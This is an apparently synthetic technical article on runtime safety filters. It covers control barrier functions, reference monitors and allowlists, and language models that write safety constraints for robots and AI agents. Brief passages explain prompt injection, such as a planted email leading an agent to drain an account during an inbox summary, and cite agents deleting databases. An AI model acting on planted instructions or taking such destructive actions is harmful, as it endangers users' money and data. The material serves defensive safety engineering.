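# Language models that write their own safety constraints, allowlists and barrier functions

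## What a runtime safety filter guarantees and what it takes as given

A runtime safety filter sits between a controller and the machine or software it controls. The filter checks every action the controller proposes against a constraint. If the action satisfies the constraint, the filter lets it through; otherwise, the filter blocks it or changes it as little as possible. Engineers have usually written constraints such as "keep thirty metres from the other aircraft" or "write no files outside this folder" by hand, well before deployment. In newer designs, a language model writes the constraint, often while the system is running, from a camera image, a user's request or a list of general principles. Control theorists and security engineers worked out the filter's guarantee for hand-written constraints, so this section covers those first.

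In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens its tutorial on runtime safety filters with this episode. The filter needs only the aircraft's state and the commanded input, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the pilot, and one proof covers a human, a neural network, or a retrained version of that network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the filter is meant to raise confidence in the whole system, and that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

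It is hard to prove anything about a language model. In robotics, a model may interpret an instruction, plan a sequence of steps, set targets and limits for a conventional controller, or turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. In software, an AI agent is a language model with access to tools, meaning functions that read an email, run a command or transfer money. An ordinary program gives the model its task and the results so far, the model picks the next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists what sets these models apart from ordinary control components: the same prompt can yield different outputs, an answer takes seconds or minutes where a control loop runs in milliseconds, and some answers are plausible but wrong. Agents have emptied users'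 inboxes and deleted production databases (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, *Sapien*, 2026).

### Control barrier functions

For robots, cars and aircraft, a common filter rests on a control barrier function (CBF). The system has a state x, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and an input u, such as wheel speeds. A model of the physics describes how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

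Here f describes how the system evolves with no input, and g describes how the input acts on it. The designer then picks a smooth function h of the state, which defines the safe set of states the system may occupy, C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. The boundary of C is where h = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) calls the system safe with respect to C when C is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in C stays in C.

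The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a set of this sort is invariant exactly when h never decreases at the boundary. A controller that waits for the boundary before reacting is not much use, though, and earlier attempts to forbid any decrease of h anywhere were far too strict, since they stopped a robot from approaching an obstacle at all. The modern condition lies between the two:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

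The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. In the simplest version, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) adopts, α multiplies h by a positive number, the gain. Then h can fall no faster than the gain times its current value. If we also write α for the gain, this gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never drops below zero if it starts at or above zero. A larger gain lets the system approach the boundary of the safe set faster and brake later. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, some available input meets the condition.

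The filter applies this at each instant by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_cmd|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u_cmd is the controller's commanded input, and the left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. The solution is the commanded input if it meets the constraint, and otherwise the nearest input that does.

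Take a robot on a flat floor that accepts velocity commands, so that dx/dt = u, and a round obstacle with centre c and radius R. A natural choice is h(x) = |x − c|² − R², which is positive outside the obstacle and zero at its edge. Its rate of change is 2(x − c)·u. For a robot at distance d from the centre, heading straight at the obstacle with speed v, the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d² − R²)/(2d)

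With R = 1 metre and a gain of 1 per second, the filter limits the approach speed to 0.75 metres per second at a distance of two metres, just under 0.1 at 1.1 metres, and zero at the edge. If the controller commands 1 metre per second towards the obstacle and 0.5 sideways at two metres, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.75 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. With a gain of 4, the limit at two metres rises to 3 metres per second, so the filter does not change the same command.

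Ames and colleagues give the theorem behind this. Suppose h is a continuously differentiable control barrier function for the system, and its gradient is non-zero everywhere on the boundary of C. Then any controller that satisfies the condition and is Lipschitz continuous (small changes of state produce proportionately small changes of input) makes C forward invariant. In the example, the gradient, 2(x − c), vanishes only at the obstacle's centre, which the designer can leave out of the region. A converse also holds. If C is closed and bounded, the gradient requirement is met, and some control law can keep the system inside C, then h is a control barrier function on C, so the condition is no stricter than safety requires.

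Each assumption can fail in practice. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if the real system departs far enough from f and g, guarantees derived from the model no longer hold. The filter can correct small errors, because h is negative outside C and the condition then forces it to rise, which steers the system back. Actuator limits are harder to handle. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet crashed, but no input can prevent the collision. The designer therefore has to shrink C to the states from which the brakes can still stop the car in time. For anything with momentum, this means h must depend on speed as well as position. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study what happens when safety and actuator limits conflict and the quadratic program has no solution. For linear systems,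 they derive tests that rule this out over a whole region.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task. A robot commanded to drive straight through the obstacle will creep towards the obstacle's edge and never get past, which still satisfies the guarantee. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) puts safety ahead of the task in the same way for cruise control. The program treats the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal, which it may sacrifice to meet the hard constraint of keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

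### Reference monitors and allowlists

Computer security has its own version of the filter, which predates the control barrier function. The Anderson Report, written for the US Air Force in 1972, introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Irvine's *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education* gives three requirements for it: every access must pass through the monitor, no attacker can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The definition of the *general reference monitor concept* from NIST, the US standards institute, now extends these requirements to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint", wording broad enough to include the robot's quadratic program.

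For an AI agent, the reference monitor is non-AI code between the model and its tools. It tests each proposed tool call against a policy, a machine-checkable set of rules, and runs the call only if the policy permits it. The simplest policy is an allowlist, which permits only the tools, commands, file paths or websites on it. An agent that sorts holiday photos might have a list with two entries, one for listing files and one for moving them. If the agent tries to send an email, the monitor blocks the call. As long as the monitor works and nothing bypasses it, an allowlist guarantees that no call outside the list runs, whatever the model outputs.

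That last clause matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that a model reads, such as a web page or a calendar invitation, and the model follows the text as an instruction. Developers have not found a reliable way to make models immune. Planted text cannot influence a reference monitor with a fixed list, because the monitor compares a tool's name with the list and does not follow instructions in the data. Even if an attacker fully controls the agent, it can call only the tools on the list.

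Some rules concern the order of events, which a plain list cannot express. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Rules like "never enter this room" and "send nothing until the manager approves" can then be written as formulas that a program can check against a sequence of actions.

The trusted computing base is security engineers' term for the parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. ATIS's entry for the same term, in a telecommunications glossary, notes that correct enforcement depends on sound, well-protected mechanisms and also on "the correct input of parameters related to the security policy", so a monitor that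 works perfectly will still enforce the wrong list if it is given one.

### The constraint comes from outside

The same is true of the robot. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines safety relative to a "user-defined" safe set, and its theorem applies only once someone has supplied that set. Suppose an engineer enters R = 1 metre for a round table whose real radius is 1.5 metres. The filter will keep the robot outside the one-metre circle, with every assumption of the theorem satisfied, but the robot can still hit the table. The set the filter protects (the enforced set) is different from the set of states that would in fact avoid harm (the truly safe set). Forward invariance is a property of the enforced set. Checking whether that set lies inside the truly safe one is what engineers call validation ("Did we build the right system?"), as opposed to verification ("Did we build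 the system right?"). Irvine draws the same distinction for software, where the reference monitor concept leaves organisations to decide their own policy.

Experts can write the constraints in advance when the setting is known and doesn't change. A factory robot behind a fence needs only a few, and there is time to check them. Homes, hospitals and offices are less predictable. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A wet-floor sign is an obstacle, but it also marks danger in the area around it. A hallway calls for different driving when it is crowded, when it is empty, and in an emergency. To write constraints for such places in advance, an expert would need to know the building and everything that might happen in it.

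Geometry alone sometimes can't determine whether a motion is safe. In an example from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, by Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, a robot arm should not carry a cup of water over a laptop, but it may carry a dry sponge along the same path. A semantic constraint depends on what things are as well as where they are. Writing these constraints by hand quickly becomes impractical, because a kitchen with fifty movable objects has 2,450 combinations of a carried object and another one beneath it, even without considering tilt or speed.

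Agents run into the same difficulty with tools. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, sending money is the right action when a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent a payment last week, but it is theft when the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. If a fixed allowlist includes the payment tool so that the agent can make the refund, a planted email can also get the agent to empty the account during the summary. Leaving the tool off the list prevents the theft but also blocks the refund.

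A set of written constraints can include wrong ones or omit needed ones. Precision is the share of written constraints that are right, and recall is the share of needed constraints that were written. If a scene calls for ten constraints and the model writes eight, of which six are right, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. For a robot with a list of forbidden regions, omissions do more harm, because a missing entry leaves a hazard open while a superfluous one mostly gets in the robot's way. For an allowlist, wrong entries do more harm, because they let an attacker in while missing ones block legitimate work.

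A language model can recognise that water ruins laptops and that a refund involves a payment, even in a room or for a request that no engineer foresaw. That makes it an obvious candidate to write the safety constraint. But Du and Chan recommend that when language models are used in control systems, their outputs pass through a safety filter before the system acts on them, because the models are fallible. If the model's output is the filter's own constraint, the filter has nothing independent to check it against, which raises the question of what the guarantee still covers.

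## Choosing hazards in a scene and turning them into barrier functions

In the smallest role a language model can have in writing a constraint, it only picks an object and a word such as "above" from a fixed vocabulary. Code that people wrote and tested beforehand then turns each pick into a barrier function. Brunke and colleagues built a detailed version of this for a robot arm.

### From camera images to a list of hazards

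The arm has seven joints, and either a person or a learned controller steers its hand. Before work starts, a depth camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software cuts each image into objects and merges the views, turning each object into a cloud of points in 3D space. CLIP, a neural network that places pictures and words in a common numerical space, then helps name each cloud after the closest match among the object categories of ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes.

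The language model, GPT-4o in these tests, works from the names. Each query contains some solved examples, a short description of the scene, the object in the robot's hand and one other object. For a cup of water near a laptop, the answers add up to this:

(laptop, above), (laptop, caution), constrained rotation

The first entry forbids the space above the laptop. The caution flag makes the hand approach the edge of that space more slowly, and the rotation flag requires the cup to stay upright. None of these three constraints applies when the hand holds a dry sponge instead. The vocabulary has twelve spatial relations, including "under" and "around", and caution and rotation are each either on or off.

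GPT-4o judges the names of objects, so a naming error carries over into the constraint. If the software labels a closed laptop as a tray, the model answers a question about water and trays rather than water and laptops.

### From the list to a quadratic program

For (laptop, above), the code copies the laptop's point cloud, shifts the copy straight up until it lies beyond the robot's reach, and fits one smooth closed surface around both clouds. This gives a column standing on the laptop. The surface is a superquadric, a type of shape that ranges from ellipsoids to rounded boxes:

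g = (|x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁)

Here x, y and z give the hand's position along the shape's own axes, and a, b and c are the shape's half-widths. When the exponents ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1, the surface g = 1 is an ellipsoid, and smaller exponents make it more like a box. No single shape of this kind fits an open laptop well, so the code fits one to the keyboard and another to the screen.

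The value of g is less than 1 inside the column and greater than 1 outside it. Setting h = g − 1 gives a function that is zero on the surface and positive wherever the hand may go. The filter controls joint speeds, so the code uses the arm's known geometry to calculate how each joint's motion changes h.

The caution flag changes α, the function that limits how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² normally and h²/4 for caution, switching the flag manually to compare the two. When h is 1, it may fall by up to 1 per second normally and 0.25 per second with caution. Both settings keep the hand out of the column.

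The filter then solves this program 45 times a second:

minimise |u − u_cmd|² + w·L(q, u) subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every barrier function h

The input u is the set of joint speeds, and q is the set of joint angles. Besides the semantic constraints, there are barrier functions for collisions with objects, collisions of the arm with itself, and joint limits.

The extra term w·L is the rotation rule. It grows as the hand turns away from its starting orientation or rotates quickly, and the weight w is zero when the hand may turn freely. Brunke and colleagues first formulate the rule as a hard limit on tilt, then soften it to a cost because a hard limit makes the program more likely to have no solution. The filter therefore balances reducing tilt against following the operator's commands, and doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright. In the tests the cost cut the hand's median rotation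 speed by 75%, but a lower median doesn't rule out a single tilt sharp enough to spill the water.

### What the tests counted

Brunke and colleagues compiled a reference set of more than 50 correct constraints to test whether GPT-4o picks the right hazards. GPT-4o reached 29% precision and 78% recall when a single prompt asked for everything at once, and 60% precision and 99% recall when separate prompts each asked about one relation or flag.

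At those rates, if a set of scenes called for 50 constraints, the single prompt would find 39 of them and add about 95 needless ones, while the separate prompts would find nearly all 50 and add about 33. For a robot, finding nearly all the constraints is worth having some needless ones, although each needless column takes away space the arm could have used. The separate prompts also require many queries. Brunke and colleagues tried one cluttered scene with 17 objects, which required 204 questions to cover twelve relations per object, not counting questions about caution or rotation. For the robot experiments, they asked each spatial question several times and took the majority answer.

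The 60% and 99% figures may overstate how well the method works, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data. The method could do worse in a kitchen that nobody tuned the prompt for.

The robot trials paired three scenes with different held objects, or an empty hand, to make eight cases. An operator steered the arm through each case five times, for 40 trajectories per method. With a cup of water among books, the arm violated at least one constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter and in 65% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, the arm violated no constraints in any of the eight cases.

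Brunke and colleagues counted a violation whenever the arm left the sets that their own system had constructed, so the zero shows only that the quadratic program enforced the list, not that the list was right. If GPT-4o had omitted (laptop, above), the operator could have carried the water across the keyboard and the count would still have been zero. The comparison with the collision-only filter has the opposite problem, because if GPT-4o had added a needless constraint, each harmless crossing of it would have counted as a violation against that filter.

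The kitchen tests are easier for outsiders to judge because the hazards are obvious. In these tests, the filter stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter also doesn't seem to slow people down. In a small user study, operators moved 132 bottles an hour with it and 120 without it.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested their system, CORE, in scenarios for a mobile robot where they had decided beforehand what counted as safe. Half of the tasks steered the robot towards a hazard. In CORE, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) applies four spatial operators, ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN, to whatever it recognises in the camera view. AROUND(wet_floor_sign) forbids a margin around the sign, and BETWEEN closes the gaps in a line of traffic cones. Code projects these regions onto a floor grid and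 sets h to the distance from the edge of the permitted area, negative outside it.

CORE succeeded in 95% of 60 simulated runs. The same filter succeeded in 98.3% when people supplied the correct constraints and in 50% when it only avoided obstacles. Ravichandran and colleagues traced CORE's failures to wrong or late constraints (3.3% of runs) and errors in locating things (1.7%). On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs, and most of the failures came from errors in locating things. The quadratic program, which is the part covered by the proof, caused no failures in simulation or on the robot.

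### When the scene moves

In some of CORE's failures, the model recognised the hazard too late. It took about four seconds per image, and the barrier argument holds only if the robot's current position is never suddenly classed as unsafe after an update. Brunke and colleagues avoid this problem by using scenes where nothing moves except what the robot carries.

In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model only has to name the most critical obstacle, preferably from a predefined list. Code then wraps one ellipsoid around that object and another around the robot's hand, and a barrier function keeps the two apart. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stand-in for this design on obstacles that move after the model has made its choice. The stand-in received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over four groups of simulated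 tasks, the robot collided in about 21% of runs when the obstacle stayed still. When the obstacle moved for a second and a half, collisions rose to 71%, only slightly below the 76% with no filter.

Park and colleagues' own filter collided in 27% of the runs with moving obstacles. It reads which object the hand is reaching for from inside the robot's controller, treats everything else as an obstacle, and tracks the positions of all the objects at every step. Much of its speed comes from skipping the slow step of judging what each object is. It would therefore keep a dry sponge and a cup of water equally far from a laptop and let both pass over it.

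### Constraints from a person's instructions

A person can also name the hazard, leaving the model only to translate it into a constraint. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a user gives a mobile robot an instruction such as "don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o then fills in a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. It uses the same fields for vaguer instructions, turning "be quiet around the bed" into some mix of distance and speed limits.

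The filter here is a form of model predictive control, so it simulates the near future before acting. At each step it samples 50 sequences of control inputs, predicts where each would take the robot, and scores each by its smallest margin from any violation. It then refines the best sequence by sampling around it. In the simpler of two versions, the robot follows the planner's command if the predicted margin exceeds 0.25 metres, and otherwise follows the safest sequence found. This method easily handles a new speed limit or a mixture of rules, which would otherwise need a new barrier function. But random sampling can miss a safe path, and the simulation covers only a short period. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee that a robot that is safe now will stay safe, but they argue that in practice a slow robot can nearly always stop.

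GPT-4o tried to translate each of twelve instructions five times. It succeeded in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight. In simulation, with perfect sensing, the robot respected the instruction in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the type of constraint. It both respected the instruction and reached the goal in 92% of runs for rules about not going beneath things, but in only 60% for hints such as "fruits can fall from the trees", where it often ran out of time.

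*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets people add constraints while the robot is driving. The vision-language model OWLv2 draws a box around whatever the person names, such as "the area surrounded by caution tape". Code then projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the failure set, the states the robot must never enter.

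Their filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For every state, it computes the smallest margin the robot would have from the failure set if it steered as well as possible against the worst possible disturbances. Where that value is negative, those disturbances can force the robot into the failure set however it steers. The planner stays in control until the robot is about to enter one of those states, when the filter takes over with the best evasive action. The reachability computation accounts for limited steering and speed automatically, whereas the designer of a control barrier function has to build them into h. However, the values must be recomputed for each new constraint. Santos and colleagues start from the previous solution to save time, but an update still took three seconds in one test.

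So the timing of an instruction matters. In a simulated home gym, an instruction given 12 seconds into the run came too late for the robot to avoid the mat entirely, and the filter could only steer it off as fast as possible. Wording also affects the size of the forbidden area. "Floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. When Feng and colleagues tested this box-drawing method with their own filter in an office, the forbidden area around the standing desk was so large that the robot never reached its goal.

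Santos and colleagues define the correct failure set as the one "in the human's mind". This gives the system an external standard, but it relies on the user to remember every hazard. If nobody mentions an expensive rug, a robot that waits for instructions will drive over it.

### What a fixed vocabulary rules out and what it cannot express

A fixed vocabulary prevents many mistakes. The model writes no formulas, so it cannot get a sign wrong in h or write a function whose gradient vanishes at the boundary. Engineers can test the code for "above" once and reuse it for every object. In Brunke and colleagues' system, the model also can't switch off the collision constraints, which code builds directly from the point clouds. A parser can reject malformed answers, such as those from Llava 13B, which never produced output in the required format in CORE's comparison of models. The model can still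 choose badly, by picking a harmless pair or leaving out a dangerous one.

This format limits what a constraint can express. (laptop, above) forbids the whole column above the laptop up to the limit of the arm's reach, and there is no way to make an exception for a cup with a lid. Brunke and colleagues list verbs such as "blocking" as future work. Other hazards concern how an action unfolds, such as toppling one object with another or setting a heavy item on a fragile surface. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that adding entries is unlikely to close the gap, because the long tail of semantic constraints is infeasible to enumerate and a state space that captures both physics and meaning is extremely hard to define.

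Some rules are about acts, and no forbidden region captures them. A humanoid robot may punch a punchbag but not a person, and the motion is nearly the same. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, have people write such rules in plain language. For each rule, the software that generates the robot's movements produces one example of the forbidden motion and one safe alternative. The barrier function measures how far a planned motion has moved from the safe example towards the forbidden one:

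h(x) = −(x − x_safe)·(x_unsafe − x_safe)/|x_unsafe − x_safe|

Here x is the whole planned motion written as a list of numbers. A text encoder selects the rules that apply by comparing them with the command and the objects in view. Across four motion generators, the filter cut dangerous events by up to 90% and left 88 to 100% of harmless motions intact. Yang and colleagues thus widen what a constraint can cover, but people still have to think of each rule in advance and write it.

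### Filters that take the sentence itself

The most open-ended alternative removes the vocabulary and trains a neural network to judge actions directly against a sentence. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) give a pretrained robot model camera images, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the position of its gripper and a text such as "avoid the milk box". A second network takes the model's internal (latent) representation of these inputs and a proposed action, and estimates the worst safety margin that would follow. It learns this estimate, which approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value, by trial and error in simulation. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a nearby action that scores better.

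The results are well short of those from the explicit pipelines, though the tasks differ. When the robot had to move a block past obstacles, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 46%, and task success fell from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to 6%. Poor vision can't fully explain the collisions, since the rate on the first task stayed at 46% when the filter was given exact object positions. The network does respond to the text, since in a separate test the robot touched the named obstacle in 26% of runs and an unmentioned object in 74%. With objects that weren't in the training data, contact with the named obstacle rose to 52%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter provides no guarantees and still handles only the types of constraint it was trained on.

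Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether newer vision-language models could define failure for such a filter. They showed eleven models 500 images, half of which contained a violation of a stated rule against disturbing certain objects. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the violations and correctly passed 95.2% of the safe images. GPT-5.5 caught 52.8% of the violations, and two models caught none. For training, they therefore used distances from the simulator instead.

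Recognising damage in a picture is a different skill from predicting that water would damage a laptop, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 99% recall. CORE's test on 100 images is more comparable, because the models had to choose the constraints. Gemma 3 27B got 91% of the permitted regions and 85% of the forbidden ones right. Qwen3-VL 30B, which reasons at length before answering, got 77% and 73% right and took 27 seconds per image. Both are fairly small models, compressed to suit a robot's onboard computer, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models would choose.

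## Writing the barrier formula or setting its strictness while the robot runs

With a fixed vocabulary, people write and test the mathematics, and the language model only supplies the missing values. If the model writes the constraint itself, as program code or as a formula for h, it can express rules outside that vocabulary, but it can also get the mathematics wrong. Other designers keep h as fixed geometry and let the model adjust only how strictly the filter applies it.

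### Constraints written as code

In *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns an instruction into a short Python function that returns True for any point in space the robot must not enter. The software samples a thousand forbidden points, adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles, and runs an ordinary path-planning algorithm. In four simulated household scenarios, the planner either found a route that obeyed the rule or correctly reported that none existed. For example, when the prompt described an animal in the kitchen as dangerous, the model forbade the area around the kitchen door, which kept the robot out.

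Llama 3.1 70B got a lot of help from its prompts. For a rule about keeping away from a fireplace, the prompt included the fire's position, its heat intensity, the safe threshold and an instruction to treat the heat as spreading in a hemisphere. The model had to turn this into code, but a person had already worked out what the danger was and how far it reached.

*Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a spacecraft manoeuvring around another. One requirement is that the spacecraft stay within 30 metres of its target for at least 15,000 seconds mid-flight. GPT-4.1-mini adds this to a mathematical description of the trajectory problem as a limit on the distance at each time step in that period. GPT-5.2 then converts the formula into code, and a conventional solver computes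 the trajectory.

Brosius and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of three requirements, and this two-step method succeeded in 91 to 96% of them. Asking GPT-5.2 for the code directly worked slightly better, at 95 to 98%. However, without the mathematical description of the original problem, the direct method succeeded in 5% of trials for one requirement and in none for the other two.

A trial counted as a success if the code ran and the trajectory behaved as required, within a margin. This can miss errors in the constraint, because a trajectory may satisfy a requirement that the code doesn't enforce. The paper's example code illustrates the risk. The third requirement limits the total velocity change in the first half of the flight to 2 millimetres per second and keeps the spacecraft behind its target for the first 75% of the flight. As printed, the code applies this limit to each of about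 100 time steps, so the total could reach about 100 times the limit. It also repeatedly checks the spacecraft's position at the midpoint instead of throughout the first 75%, which would let the spacecraft overtake its target soon after the midpoint.

### Barrier formulas written from scratch

A planner only needs to know which points are forbidden. A barrier filter also uses the value of h and how fast it changes, so the model has to supply a whole function. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, tried this for a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. If e is the car's distance from the centre line and e_max is the largest distance allowed, their hand-written function is

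h(e) = 1 − (e/e_max)²

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ask models to write new formulas for the same rule. The prompt requires h to be at least zero on the centre line and at most zero at both limits, e = e_max and e = −e_max. They plot each model's share of valid formulas without stating the rates, and report that more advanced models did better. *BarrierBench* (2025) gives figures for the related task of finding formulas that prove a system never reaches an unsafe state. A single prompt succeeded on 41% of 100 systems with Claude Sonnet 4 and on 17% with GPT-4o, both much weaker than current models.

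Checking three points isn't enough to establish that a formula describes the right set. One of the model-written examples in the appendix is

h(e) = exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1

This is zero on the centre line and about −0.63 at both limits, so it meets all three conditions. But it is negative everywhere except on the centre line, so a car two centimetres off centre would count as unsafe. This may be a misprint, since subtracting exp(−1), about 0.37, instead of 1 would give the intended set. An example in the prompt, cos(πe/(2e_max)), has a more dangerous fault because it becomes positive again beyond three times e_max. With a limit of 3 metres, a car 10 metres from the centre line would count as safe. To catch such errors, engineers would have to check h everywhere the car might go, and then prove that the car's steering and brakes can satisfy the barrier condition.

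Different correct formulas for the same set can make an ordinary barrier filter behave differently. Suppose the limit is 3 metres, the gain is 1 per second, and the filter controls the car's sideways speed directly. At 1.5 metres from the centre, the hand-written formula lets the car drift outwards at up to 2.25 metres per second, while 1 − (|e|/e_max)³, another of the model-written examples, allows up to 3.5.

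Wang and colleagues avoid this by applying the barrier condition to a probability. Their controller estimates how likely the car is to stay inside the set over a coming period, and limits how fast that probability may fall towards a chosen minimum, such as 90%. Only the sign of h affects the estimate, so four model-written formulas produced overlapping paths. The set would still be wrong if a formula had the wrong sign somewhere.

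In the main experiments, the model chooses e_max (3, 5 or 10 metres) and the initial estimate of the road's friction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.9) based on what the user says, but doesn't write a formula. On a simulated icy road, with users asking first for an aggressive ride and then for a cautious one, the car stayed within 3 metres of the centre 96 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Two other adaptive controllers kept it there 39 to 72% of the time.

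When users wrongly said the road was dry, the models' initial friction estimates averaged 0.82 to 0.90, but measurements from the car brought the estimate down to about 0.35, within the true range. The car's sensors can't correct e_max in the same way. If the model sets it to 10 metres, which would let the car leave an ordinary lane entirely, no measurement of the road will show that the limit is too wide.

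### Setting only the gain

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) leaves much less to the model. Its system, AlphaAdj, uses h = |x − c|² − R² for each obstacle, with R calculated from the sizes of the robot and the obstacle. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield to what the camera shows, and this caution score changes only the gain.

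Waiting for the model to write out an answer would take too long. AlphaAdj instead reads the probability p(d) that the model assigns to each digit d from 0 to 9 as the next one in its answer, and calculates a weighted average:

s = (1/10) · Σ d·p(d) / Σ p(d)

If the model gives 60% to the digit 5 and 40% to 6, the score is 0.54. The software passes the score through an S-shaped curve, which stretches differences in the middle of the range, and uses the result, s̃, to set the gain:

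α = 0.05 + (α_cap − 0.05)(1 − s̃), but never below 0.10

The cap, α_cap, depends only on the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. When that distance is at least 1.5 metres, the cap is 0.60 for a stationary robot and 0.30 at the top speed of 0.5 metres per second. It falls to 0.20 close to an obstacle. The model scored a cardboard box 0.357 and a person 0.513, which at top speed in open space gives gains of about 0.22 and 0.14. If the model fails to detect the person and returns a score of zero, the gain equals the cap, and the robot drives as it would have without the model.

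Du and Chan warn that using language to set the parameters of a predictive controller gives up the controller's formal guarantees. Changing only the gain is safer, because h can't cross zero even when the gain varies, provided the robot can always obey the filter. If the gain drops from 0.30 to 0.10, the permitted approach speed immediately falls to a third of its previous value. A small robot can slow down that quickly, but a loaded lorry can't. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) therefore train neural networks to predict, while the system runs, whether a proposed gain will work within the actuators' limits over a short period.

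In simulation, AlphaAdj kept 1.546 metres from a person and 1.141 metres from a harmless object of the same size in the same place. Three barrier methods that didn't use the camera, including the one by Kim and colleagues, treated both the same. AlphaAdj's path around the harmless object was only 1.4% longer than with the cap alone. A fixed low gain that kept a similar distance from people made that path 5% longer.

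The scores don't always separate people clearly from objects. A barrel scored 0.479, close to the person's 0.513, so the robot would give both almost the same gain. A hospital bed scored 0.553, which Chen and Chandra consider reasonable because beds can move. They also tested GPT-5.6, a larger model, on five matched pairs of images. The average gap between person and object rose from 0.14 to 0.80, but the model was too slow to use while the robot was driving.

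The extra clearance also helped when people moved, a case the barrier proof doesn't cover because the formula treats each obstacle as stationary. When a person walked across the robot's path at 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, the robot collided if it used only the cap, while AlphaAdj avoided collisions up to 0.85. In a cluttered warehouse where a standing person suddenly started walking, AlphaAdj was the only one of the four methods to avoid contact, and it did so in every trial. However, Chen and Chandra highlight conditions where AlphaAdj succeeded and the others failed, taken from a larger set of tests, and they don't give an overall success rate.

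### Changing the constraint in motion

Changing R is more serious than changing the gain, because it changes the safe set. Take h = |x − c|² − R² with a gain of 1 per second and R = 0.30 metres. A robot 0.50 metres from the centre has h = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 and may approach at up to 0.16 metres per second. Suppose the model then recognises the object as a hot stove and raises R to 0.60 metres. The robot hasn't moved, but h is now 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. The invariance theorem only covers a robot that starts inside the safe set, so it no longer applies. Seffo and colleagues likewise assume that the robot starts outside the forbidden region, which may be false when the model adds a rule mid-journey.

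The robot is already inside the new boundary, so the filter can only make it retreat. The condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0.11, which means the robot must at first back away at 0.11 metres per second or faster. If it backs away only as fast as the filter requires, it slows as it nears the edge and never gets out. After three seconds it is still about half a centimetre inside.

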